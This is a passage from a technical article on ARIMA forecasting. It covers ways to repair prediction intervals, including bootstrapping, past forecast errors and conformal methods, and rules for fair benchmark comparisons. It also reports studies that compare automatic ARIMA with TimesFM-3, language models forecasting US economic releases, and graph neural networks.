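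4. Starting from the actual latest observations, simulate a future path with the refitted model and newly drawn residuals.
5. Repeat about 1,000 times and read off the percentiles at each horizon.

Many software options labelled "bootstrap" skip steps 2 and 3 and only resample future shocks. That allows for non-normal shocks but leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients and orders. Ellis's M3 test used this simpler version for ARIMA, and its coverage, at 70% and 86%, was lower than the formula's. One likely reason is that residuals tend to be smaller than real forecast errors.

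Choosing the orders again at each refit takes much longer. At about one second per automatic ARIMA fit, 1,000 repetitions take 17 minutes for one series, or about 12 days for 1,000 series on a single processor. Re-estimating only the coefficients is faster but leaves out uncertainty about the orders. Neither method accounts for other errors in the model, because the artificial histories are generated from that model. Chatfield warns that practitioners tend not to report bootstraps that work badly, and cites a study of growth curves by Meade and Islam in which the bootstrap intervals were far too narrow.

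### Using past forecast errors

Past forecast errors reflect all the causes of error at the time, including a wrong model. To build an interval for horizon h, Lee and Scholtes collect past h-step errors from models fitted to a rolling window of fixed length, as in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasting. They then add percentiles of these errors to the latest point forecast, or use the errors' mean and standard deviation if the errors are roughly normally distributed. Including the mean also corrects the forecast for bias.

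With 120 observations and a window of 30, there are 81 errors at ten steps. The table compares the coverage of nominal 80% intervals at that horizon, using the version based on the errors' mean and standard deviation:

| True process | Model fitted | Standard formula | Past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | AR(1) | 74.0% | 73.6% |
| AR(1) | Random walk | 91.6% | 76.8% |
| Random walk | AR(1) | 67.5% | 72.8% |
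| AR(1) | AR(1) with a constant bias of 1 | 68.7% | 74.7% |

Using past forecast errors to set the intervals removes most of the coverage error caused by choosing the wrong model, but coverage is still several points too low. Lee and Scholtes found the same robustness for nine real exchange rates. One month ahead, 80% intervals from an AR(1) covered 76% to 83% of outcomes with the formula and 78% to 84% with past errors. At longer horizons, the choice between an AR(1) and a random walk affected coverage heavily with the formula but much less with past errors.

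The method needs stationary data, so a trending series has to be differenced first. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for horizons of up to ten periods. The estimation window is kept at a fixed length because errors from a growing window tend to shrink as the estimates improve. The resulting intervals are averages over past conditions, so they do not widen in a volatile period. If there are few errors at each horizon, smoothing across neighbouring horizons helps. Krüger and Plett do this for forecasts of German GDP, where they have 1,307 errors across 525 horizons. They model the spread of the errors as a function that can only rise with the horizon.

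*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* tests whether in-sample residuals, which need no repeated fitting, work as well. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026) took 14,407 monthly series from the M4 competition, each with 324 observations, and forecast the last 12 months at horizons of 1 to 12. They measured the percentage improvement in CRPS over the forecast package's normal distributions. These are the results for automatic ARIMA:

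| Method | In-sample residuals | Out-of-sample errors |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression (percentiles depend on the point forecast) | 4.53% | 3.91% |
| Conformal prediction (percentiles of absolute errors) | 3.67% | 3.37% |
| Historical simulation (percentiles of signed errors) | 3.52% | 3.15% |
| GARCH (variance changes over time) | 2.67% | 1.78% |

Across ARIMA and two other models, in-sample residuals did better than the out-of-sample methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. The out-of-sample methods had 72 fewer errors to work with, which may explain part of the difference. Producing ARIMA forecasts took 1.1 seconds per series, compared with 3.3 minutes to reconstruct the past forecasts that the out-of-sample methods need.

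This does not contradict Lee and Scholtes, who used errors at the horizon being forecast. Zaborowski and colleagues used only one-step errors and relied on each model's own formula to widen the distribution at longer horizons. Their in-sample versions also took the one-step scale from the model. The gains therefore come largely from a better-shaped distribution, and neither version could correct the rapid widening caused by differencing the series once too often. The study reports no coverage figures, so a 4% better CRPS does not show that 95% intervals contain 95% of outcomes.

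### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from ranked past errors and guarantees its coverage if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new absolute error is then equally likely to take any of the k + 1 ranks when it is added to k past ones. An interval that extends by the r-th smallest past absolute error on either side of the forecast therefore contains the outcome with probability at least r/(k + 1). A 95% interval needs at least 19 past errors, and with exactly 19 it has to use the largest.

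Applying this rule to the errors from the rolling check gives these half-widths for electricity forecasts made in 2003:

| Horizon | 80%, formula | 80%, past errors | 95%, formula | 95%, past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 66 | 62 | 101 | 198 |
| 5 years | 152 | 209 | 233 | 287 |
| 10 years | 224 | 276 | 343 | 361 |

Each 95% half-width from past errors equals the largest error at its horizon, so these half-widths are very unstable. The one-year half-width is the 1989 error. The 80% intervals use less extreme errors and are more informative. Judged against them, the formula's intervals seem about right at one year but too narrow at five and ten.

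The coverage guarantee does not apply here because these errors are not exchangeable. They overlap, their typical size changed over time, and the later ones come from better-estimated models. Researchers have developed two kinds of guarantee for dependent data.

One kind of conformal method still makes some assumptions about the process. He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, assume a stationary series and build a region meant to contain the whole future path. They divide the squared error at each horizon by its recent average, so that distant forecasts don't dominate, and give more weight to past periods with similar conditions. They also bound how far coverage can depart from its target as dependence and overlap increase. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and a series with a changing trend or variance doesn't meet its conditions.

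Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, drop the assumption of stationarity and adjust the intervals as outcomes arrive. In the simplest version, each end of the interval has a threshold q for each horizon, and the forecaster updates it by

new q = old q + η(miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the latest outcome fell beyond that end and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate for that end, and η sets the step size. With α = 0.025, a miss raises the threshold by 0.975η and a hit lowers it by 0.025η, so the threshold settles only if about one outcome in 40 is a miss. Adding up T updates gives

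average miss rate = α + (last q − first q)/(ηT)

As long as the thresholds stay within bounds, the last term shrinks towards zero, however the data behave.

Their full method, AcMCP, adds a correction for accumulated misses and a forecast of the next error, based on earlier errors at the same horizon and errors at shorter horizons from the same origin. Under conditions on the errors and the updating rule, long-run coverage is at least the stated level at every horizon, with no assumption about how the data's distribution changes. In simulations and on data for electricity demand and spending on eating out, the intervals were often narrower than those from a version that ignored the links between horizons, with similar coverage. AcMCP did not consistently outperform a simpler adaptive method whose step size had been tuned on the test data.

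This guarantee applies to average coverage over many forecasts at one horizon, so coverage may differ from 95% for the next forecast or for a whole path. Feedback is also slow because the outcome of an h-step forecast arrives h periods later. The delay is fine for hourly electricity demand, but with annual data and a ten-year horizon, the first adjustment comes after ten years. Misses are also rare, since a 2.5% tail should produce only one in 40 forecasts on average. The method is available in the R package conformalForecast.

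### Which repair to use

With fewer than about 50 observations, there are too few past errors to estimate percentiles reliably, and simulating the parameters is the best-supported choice. The forecaster should keep the model small and use the drift formula where it applies. An 80% interval is easier to check than a 95% one. Chatfield notes that Granger proposed 50% intervals, which are less sensitive to outliers and wrong assumptions, but Chatfield considers an even chance of a miss undesirable.

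With about 50 to 120 observations, bootstrapping with refitting is worth the computing time if the software chose the orders. Fitting both ARIMA and exponential smoothing, then using the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit of their intervals, takes less computing time. In Ellis's M3 test, the coverage of these combined intervals was close to the stated level. The method works less well with more models. freerangestats.info's *forecastHybrid 0.3.0 on CRAN* (2016) reports Hyndman's objection that six models gave far too wide a range for atmospheric carbon dioxide. A single bad model is enough to make the range too wide.

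With at least 120 observations and a horizon of up to about ten periods, intervals built from past forecast errors at each horizon are the better default, especially when it is unclear whether the series needs differencing. If repeated fitting is too slow because there are thousands of series, rescaled in-sample residuals are a reasonable substitute at short horizons. Errors from related short series can be pooled after dividing each error by its own series' σ, as Farmer and Lafond did for technology costs. Online conformal methods suit systems that issue forecasts continually and receive hundreds of outcomes at the horizon of interest.

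No correction to the intervals can be checked properly when the forecast horizon is a large fraction of the history. A ten-year interval for electricity generation depends mostly on assumptions about future growth. A planner who thinks growth might change should plan for a range closer to the much wider one from Hyndman and Khandakar's exponential smoothing model than to the ±361 from past errors.

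## How the benchmarks compare with other forecasting methods

Good forecasting methods often differ by only a few percent in average error, so the way an analyst sets up a comparison can determine which method ranks first. Analysts can easily put the benchmark at a disadvantage by accident, and published tests of automatic ARIMA vary a lot in how well they avoid this.

### Rules for a fair comparison

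Every method should forecast from the same origin, over the same horizons and with the same information. This is harder with economic data because statistical agencies revise their figures for months or years. A test on today's version of an old series uses revised figures that were not available at the time of the forecast.

The analyst should fix each method's settings before seeing any test results. Choosing them afterwards risks the kind of false success that Gogas found in 32% of simulated data sets. An analyst who tunes the new method by hand should put the same effort into the benchmark.

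Comparing methods from a single forecast origin is not enough, because the result can depend on chance. With 2003 as the origin, the naive forecast of electricity generation in 2025 beat the random walk with drift only because growth happened to stop. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reserves the last 10% of each data set and forecasts it in successive, non-overlapping windows.

Averaging errors over many series requires a scaled measure such as MASE, because otherwise the series with the largest values dominate the average. The measure also has to suit the forecast's purpose. *Foundation or Formula?* includes simulated product sales that are zero in about 70% of periods. Forecasting zero every time gave the lowest MASE of any method on these series, but a shop using that forecast would never order stock. Compared with Google's pretrained network TimesFM-3, automatic ARIMA had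 a much worse MASE but a lower squared error, because ARIMA forecasts the mean and the network forecasts the median.

Finally, the analyst should test whether the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. For each forecast, the Diebold–Mariano test subtracts one method's error from the other's, usually after squaring both. It then divides the average difference by its standard error. For the 20 one-year electricity forecasts from 1984 to 2003, the average squared error was 10,143 without drift and 4,550 with it. Dividing the difference of 5,593 by its standard error of 1,931 gives a ratio of 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drift model's advantage. At longer horizons, the forecast periods overlap, so the standard error has to allow for correlation between the errors.

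### When each benchmark is harder to beat

An ARIMA model beats a random walk with drift only if its extra terms remove more forecast error than estimating them adds. Suppose successive changes have correlation r. An autoregressive term with a known coefficient lowers the one-step variance by a fraction r², but estimating the coefficient from n changes raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about 1/n. The term therefore helps if r² is greater than about 1/n. With 54 changes, r has to be above 0.14 or below −0.14. The electricity series has a correlation of 0.12, so the random walk with drift is slightly harder to beat, as it was in the cross-validation up to 2003.

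Choosing the orders from the data adds to the cost. The table shows the average MASE over 12 steps in the simulations from *Foundation or Formula?*, with 200 series in each row for each process:

| Observations | ARIMA(1,1,1) data: naive | ARIMA(1,1,1) data: automatic ARIMA | AR(1) data: naive | AR(1) data: automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.41 | 5.28 | 1.65 | 1.49 |
| 48 | 4.25 | 4.68 | 1.63 | 1.42 |
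| 96 | 4.13 | 3.94 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| 200 | 4.51 | 4.20 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

The series on the left came from an ARIMA process with drift, yet with 24 observations the automatic ARIMA's error was 20% larger than the naive forecast's. The true drift was only 0.3 per period, against shocks with a standard deviation of 2, so ignoring it added little error. With 200 observations, ARIMA was 7% better. The AR(1) series on the right return to a fixed mean, which the naive forecast does not account for, and ARIMA was better at every length.

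Exchange rates are the classic case in which the random walk is hard to beat. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted basket. They compared a random walk with time-series models and with economic models that used variables such as money supplies and interest rates. At horizons of one to twelve months, the random walk was as accurate as any of the others, even though Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models the actual future values of their explanatory variables, which a real forecaster would not have.

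Later work mainly changed how this result is interpreted. Engel and West (2005), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, showed that an exchange rate can behave almost like a random walk even if an economic model of it is correct. This happens when the rate depends mostly on expectations about the distant future and the underlying economic variables are very persistent. A model's failure to beat the random walk is therefore weak evidence against the economic theory behind it, though it still matters to anyone who needs a forecast.

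Rossi's review *Exchange Rate Predictability* (2013) concludes that predictability depends on the variables, horizon, period, model and evaluation method. Predictability was clearest for simple linear models with few estimated coefficients, and the random walk without drift was the hardest benchmark to beat. The evaluation method matters because estimating a larger model's extra coefficients adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West proposed a test that removes this noise before comparing squared errors, to check whether the extra variables contain any information. Variables that do contain information can still make the forecasts worse because of this noise.

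### The M-competitions

ARIMA's reputation has depended heavily on the M-competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues compared methods on large collections of series with the final values held back. Simple exponential smoothing methods beat ARIMA early on. They blame these defeats on the mistaken beliefs that the model that best fit past data would forecast best and that patterns in the data would stay the same.

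One study measured progress in forecasting by running methods from different periods on data from the M1, M3 and M4 competitions. The most accurate by MASE was FFORMA, which came second in M4 and combines standard methods with weights that depend on the features of each series. A plain average of automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing was almost as accurate and faster to compute. The ranking was less clear with percentage errors. This was not a blind test, because developers of the newer methods could have studied the series. The result for the plain average is still useful, because it shows that a method that beats ARIMA alone may be less accurate than a combination that takes two lines of code.

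### A simulation with TimesFM-3

Google released TimesFM-3 on August 31, 2026. It has 330 million parameters, and Google trained it on more than a trillion observations. *Foundation or Formula?* compares the model with a seasonal naive forecast (which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier), exponential smoothing, Theta (a related method with a drift term), automatic ARIMA, and an average of the last three.

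The researchers simulated 7,200 new series, which the network cannot have seen in training. They used nine processes:

- four ARIMA processes, one of them seasonal
- a seasonal exponential smoothing process
- a series with a sudden shift in level
- growth that levels off (a logistic curve)
- intermittent sales
- an AR(1) whose shocks vary in size over time

Each process supplied 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, making 36 scenarios. The forecasts covered 12 steps.

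A written protocol set out the processes, methods, tests and five hypotheses 22 minutes before the first forecasts were produced. The protocol was kept in the study's own archive and received its first outside timestamp a day later. The findings from the worst-case comparisons, the check on order selection and the longer forecasts are exploratory, because these analyses were devised after the main results were seen.

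TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 scenarios and ARIMA in 10. In direct tests, TimesFM-3 was significantly better than ARIMA in 11 scenarios, significantly worse in nine, and not clearly different in 16. The tests were unlikely to detect differences below about 6%.

With 24 observations from an AR(1), automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 1.485, TimesFM-3 had 1.417, and an ARIMA model that was given the true orders and estimated only the coefficients had 1.351. Choosing the orders therefore increased ARIMA's error by 9.9%, and the increase reached 13.9% among the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes. With the true orders, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 scenarios. Most of the difficulty on short series came from choosing the orders, which is another reason to restrict the search to small models.

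**Seasonal series.** The seasonal ARIMA process produced the worst result for both methods:

| Monthly observations | Seasonal naive | Automatic ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.03 | 2.28 | 1.32 |
| 48 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| 96 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 1.16 |

With two years of data, the automatic search did not choose a seasonal model for any of the 200 series, and ARIMA's error was 2.22 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, the best method. TimesFM-3 did worst relative to the best method with 200 observations, when its error was 1.31 times as large. With at least four years of data, ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

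The figure of 2.22 depends heavily on the two-year seasonal series, without which ARIMA's worst ratio was 1.62. In a variant with randomly drawn parameters, where the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves, the worst ratios were 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. ARIMA's ratio was lower there because the seasonal naive forecast was no longer given the period, which made the best available method worse. ARIMA's own forecasts had not improved. The practical lesson is to include the seasonal naive forecast as a benchmark when working with two years of monthly data.

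Other pretrained networks were less consistent than TimesFM-3. The worst ratios for TimesFM-2.5, TiRex, Chronos-2 and Chronos-Bolt ranged from 2.18 to 3.06, about the same as ARIMA's or worse.

**Longer horizons.** The researchers regenerated the series and forecast 48 steps ahead. The worst ratios below exclude the logistic process:

| Steps ahead | Worst ratio, ARIMA | Worst ratio, TimesFM-3 | 80% interval coverage, ARIMA | 80% interval coverage, TimesFM-3 |
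|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 2.11 | 1.31 | 0.760 | 0.788 |
| 13–24 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| 25–48 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 0.720 | 0.760 |

Beyond 24 steps, ARIMA's worst case was less bad than TimesFM-3's, although TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario. TimesFM-3 failed badly at long horizons on the logistic process. With 200 observations, the series had levelled off near a value of 200 before the forecast began, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for the naive forecast. On the same process with 48 observations and a 12-step horizon, when growth was still under way, the naive forecast's error was 5.65 times that of the best method.

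ARIMA's coverage fell from 76.0% to 72.0%, so its intervals did not widen enough with the horizon. The 76.0% is an average, and coverage varied widely between processes. In the 12-step study, ARIMA's 80% intervals contained 98.6% of outcomes after a shift in level, because the shift inflated the estimated variance, but only 72.4% for the seasonal exponential smoothing process. TimesFM-3's coverage was closer to 80% on average but also varied widely between scenarios.

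The ARIMA in this study is close to the standard algorithm. The researchers used StatsForecast's defaults and reran the seasonal series with R's forecast package, which reproduced the failure on two years of data. Speed and licensing may matter as much as accuracy. ARIMA took about 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on a processor running 12 threads. However, TimesFM-3's licence does not allow commercial use without a separate agreement.

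### Results on real series

*Foundation or Formula?* also tests the methods on 1,000 monthly series from M4, using the competition's official 18-month test period. To see how much the length of the history matters, the researchers repeated the forecasts with only the latest part of each series. These are the MASE values:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
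| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Average of ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

With full histories (median length 281 months), ARIMA's error was about 1% larger than TimesFM-3's. The difference was not significant in a test over up to three origins per series (p = 0.27). FFORMA, at 0.889, was more accurate than either. With 24 months of history, ARIMA's error was 12% larger than TimesFM-3's, as the simulations would suggest. The sample leaves out series with fewer than 120 observations, so it favours methods that need long histories.

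The second test used 101 monthly US economic series. From December 2024, each method forecast January 2025 through June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE at 0.540, compared with 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The difference between ARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's mean because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates, too far. Its median error was 0.426, close to ARIMA's 0.411.

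This is weaker evidence than 101 independent series would provide, because all the forecasts have the same origin and the series share the same eighteen months of economic events. ARIMA's 80% intervals contained 91% of the outcomes, compared with 78% on M4, which shows how much coverage can depend on the period. The table of results also omits the plain random walk, the natural benchmark for levels of prices, employment and interest rates. The seasonal naive forecast scored 0.896, but copying last year's value is a poor rule for a series with a trend.

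### Language models and economic releases

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models from 2025 with benchmarks that include an automatic ARIMA and the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. In a live task called LiveMacroEval, the models searched the web and estimated sixteen US indicators, including inflation, payrolls and GDP, every hour until the official release. The main results cover November 2025 to March 2026.

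Their main score gives more weight to indicators that move the stock market. For each release, they multiply the forecast's departure from the Bloomberg median by the past effect of such surprises on S&P 500 futures. This gives a predicted price move, which they compare with the actual move:

score = (S_B − S_M)/(S_B + S_M)

S_M is the model's sum of squared errors, and S_B is the same sum for a forecast that always predicts no move, as the Bloomberg median implies. A model that scores zero is as accurate as the Bloomberg median, and higher scores are better. The table averages each model's scores over its last five forecasts before a release. The last column converts the score into squared error.

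| Forecaster | Score | Squared error compared with the Bloomberg median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.010 | 2% higher |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.055 | 12% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.101 | 22% higher |
| Automatic ARIMA | −0.119 | 27% higher |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.124 | 28% higher |

Three of the four language models scored above ARIMA, and Qwen3-80B was about level with it. GPT-5 scored +0.004 on the final forecast before each release, a statistical tie with the Bloomberg median. The ranking depends somewhat on timing, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.132 and fell below ARIMA when Zhao and colleagues used the median forecast from the day before each release.

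Unlike Hyndman and Khandakar's algorithm, their ARIMA takes d from codes in an economic database instead of testing for it, minimises AIC instead of AICc, and allows up to 12 lagged values. It also accepts non-stationary and non-invertible coefficients. For the two purchasing managers' indices, it is an AR(1) on the logarithm. The choice between AIC and AICc should matter little for series covering several decades, but accepting unstable coefficients could occasionally produce a bad forecast.

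ARIMA's larger handicap is that it makes one forecast for each release and never updates it, while the language models receive news until the last hour. According to Zhao and colleagues, the ARIMA forecast for March uses the version of the data available before March. It would therefore lack the February inflation figure, which normally comes out in mid-March, before the language models start forecasting. The gap between the language models and ARIMA reflects both newer information and any skill in using it. Refitting ARIMA after each release would better separate the two.

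The Bloomberg median is a fairer comparison because economists also follow the news, and no language model clearly beat it overall. The sample is small, with at most five monthly releases per indicator, and two of the sixteen indicators account for 61% of the weight. All four models are more than a year old, so the results may understate what current models can do.

### ARIMA against graph networks

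Graph neural networks forecast many connected series together, such as traffic at neighbouring road sensors. In *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models*, Martin, Heilig and colleagues (2026) reran simple models on nine data sets that researchers commonly use to test these networks. The ARIMA models forecast each location only from its own past.

The ARIMA benchmarks did surprisingly well on weekly chickenpox cases in 20 areas. The mean squared error was 0.827 for plain ARIMA and 0.728 after adding sine and cosine terms for the yearly pattern, compared with 0.779 for the best graph network on its own. Most of the networks did not receive the yearly terms, so the comparison slightly favours ARIMA. On daily views of Wikipedia's mathematics pages, a seasonal ARIMA had an error of 0.479, compared with 0.431 for the best network and 0.565 for another graph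 network. ARIMA did badly on bicycle deliveries, with an error of 1.676 against 0.714, but that data set covers only 36 weeks, and the test used the last tenth of them.

In their audit, Martin and colleagues also found that a popular software library distributes the chickenpox data already differenced, as weekly changes instead of case counts. When they restored the original counts, ARIMA with yearly terms still had the lowest error of the 13 models they compared, at 0.510 against 0.525 for the best network.

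On the six traffic data sets, the graph networks were clearly more accurate, but comparisons with earlier baselines had overstated the gap. The networks usually receive the time of day as an input. On PEMS04, an autoregression without that input had an average error 52% higher than the best network's, and adding it reduced the gap to 20%. Across the six data sets, the improved linear models had errors roughly 15–35% higher than the networks'. Road traffic suits graph networks because congestion spreads from one sensor to the next.

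These baselines also differ from standard automatic ARIMA. For the smaller data sets, Martin and colleagues limited p + d to the number of past values that the networks receive, which is four weeks for chickenpox. This makes the comparison fairer but may understate what an unrestricted ARIMA could do. The limit is not strict, because a moving-average term indirectly uses the whole history. For traffic, the baseline is a set of direct forecasts from the last 12 values, with no differencing or moving-average terms, so it is not really an ARIMA. Direct forecasts may be more accurate than iterated ones if 12 lags are too few, so it is unclear whether using them weakens the benchmark.

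### Contaminated tests and weak baselines

A pretrained model's training data may contain the test series, in which case a good score partly reflects memorization. ARIMA does not have this problem. *Foundation or Formula?* cites Meyer and colleagues' 2025 finding that, of 401 data sets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models, only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Even with the test series removed, training data that extend past the forecast origin can include other series affected by the same recession or heat wave, which breaks the rule about equal information.

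Developers have responded by keeping training and test data apart. Aksu and colleagues published about 230 billion observations for training and a separate test set. Google used that training collection for TimesFM-3, but added Wikipedia page views, Google searches and synthetic series that it has not fully documented. Even when the data sets are separate, the training data may still contain series related to those in the test data.

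A network can't have memorised the outcomes of newly simulated data, but if it trained on synthetic series, it may have seen the same type of process. In *Foundation or Formula?*, TimesFM-3's advantage over ARIMA was about 4–6% larger on the processes that no classical model describes correctly. Prior exposure to similar processes could explain this, but so could ARIMA's use of the wrong model. Forecasting values that do not exist yet, as LiveMacroEval does, is the cleanest solution, but the samples are small and the results take a long time to arrive.

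Poorly implemented benchmarks, which Bergmeir criticised in papers on pretrained models, also exaggerated the gap on the traffic data. Even careful researchers can miss this problem. On one set of seasonal simulations, StatsForecast's automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 2.41, while R's version had 1.04, because the Python optimiser had settled on a poor value for one parameter. The researchers found the error only because they ran both packages.

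Using default settings is defensible because a company with thousands of series cannot tune each one. TimesFM-3 also ran with default settings, and its worst ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.27 with its developers' own evaluation settings. The classical methods even had an advantage in the main simulations, because the researchers gave them the seasonal period. When TimesFM-3 received the month of the year as an extra input, its error rose in seven of eight seasonal scenarios. Default settings are fair for comparing what users get without expert help, but they do not show how well ARIMA could do if someone plotted the series, noticed the yearly pattern and fitted a model with it.
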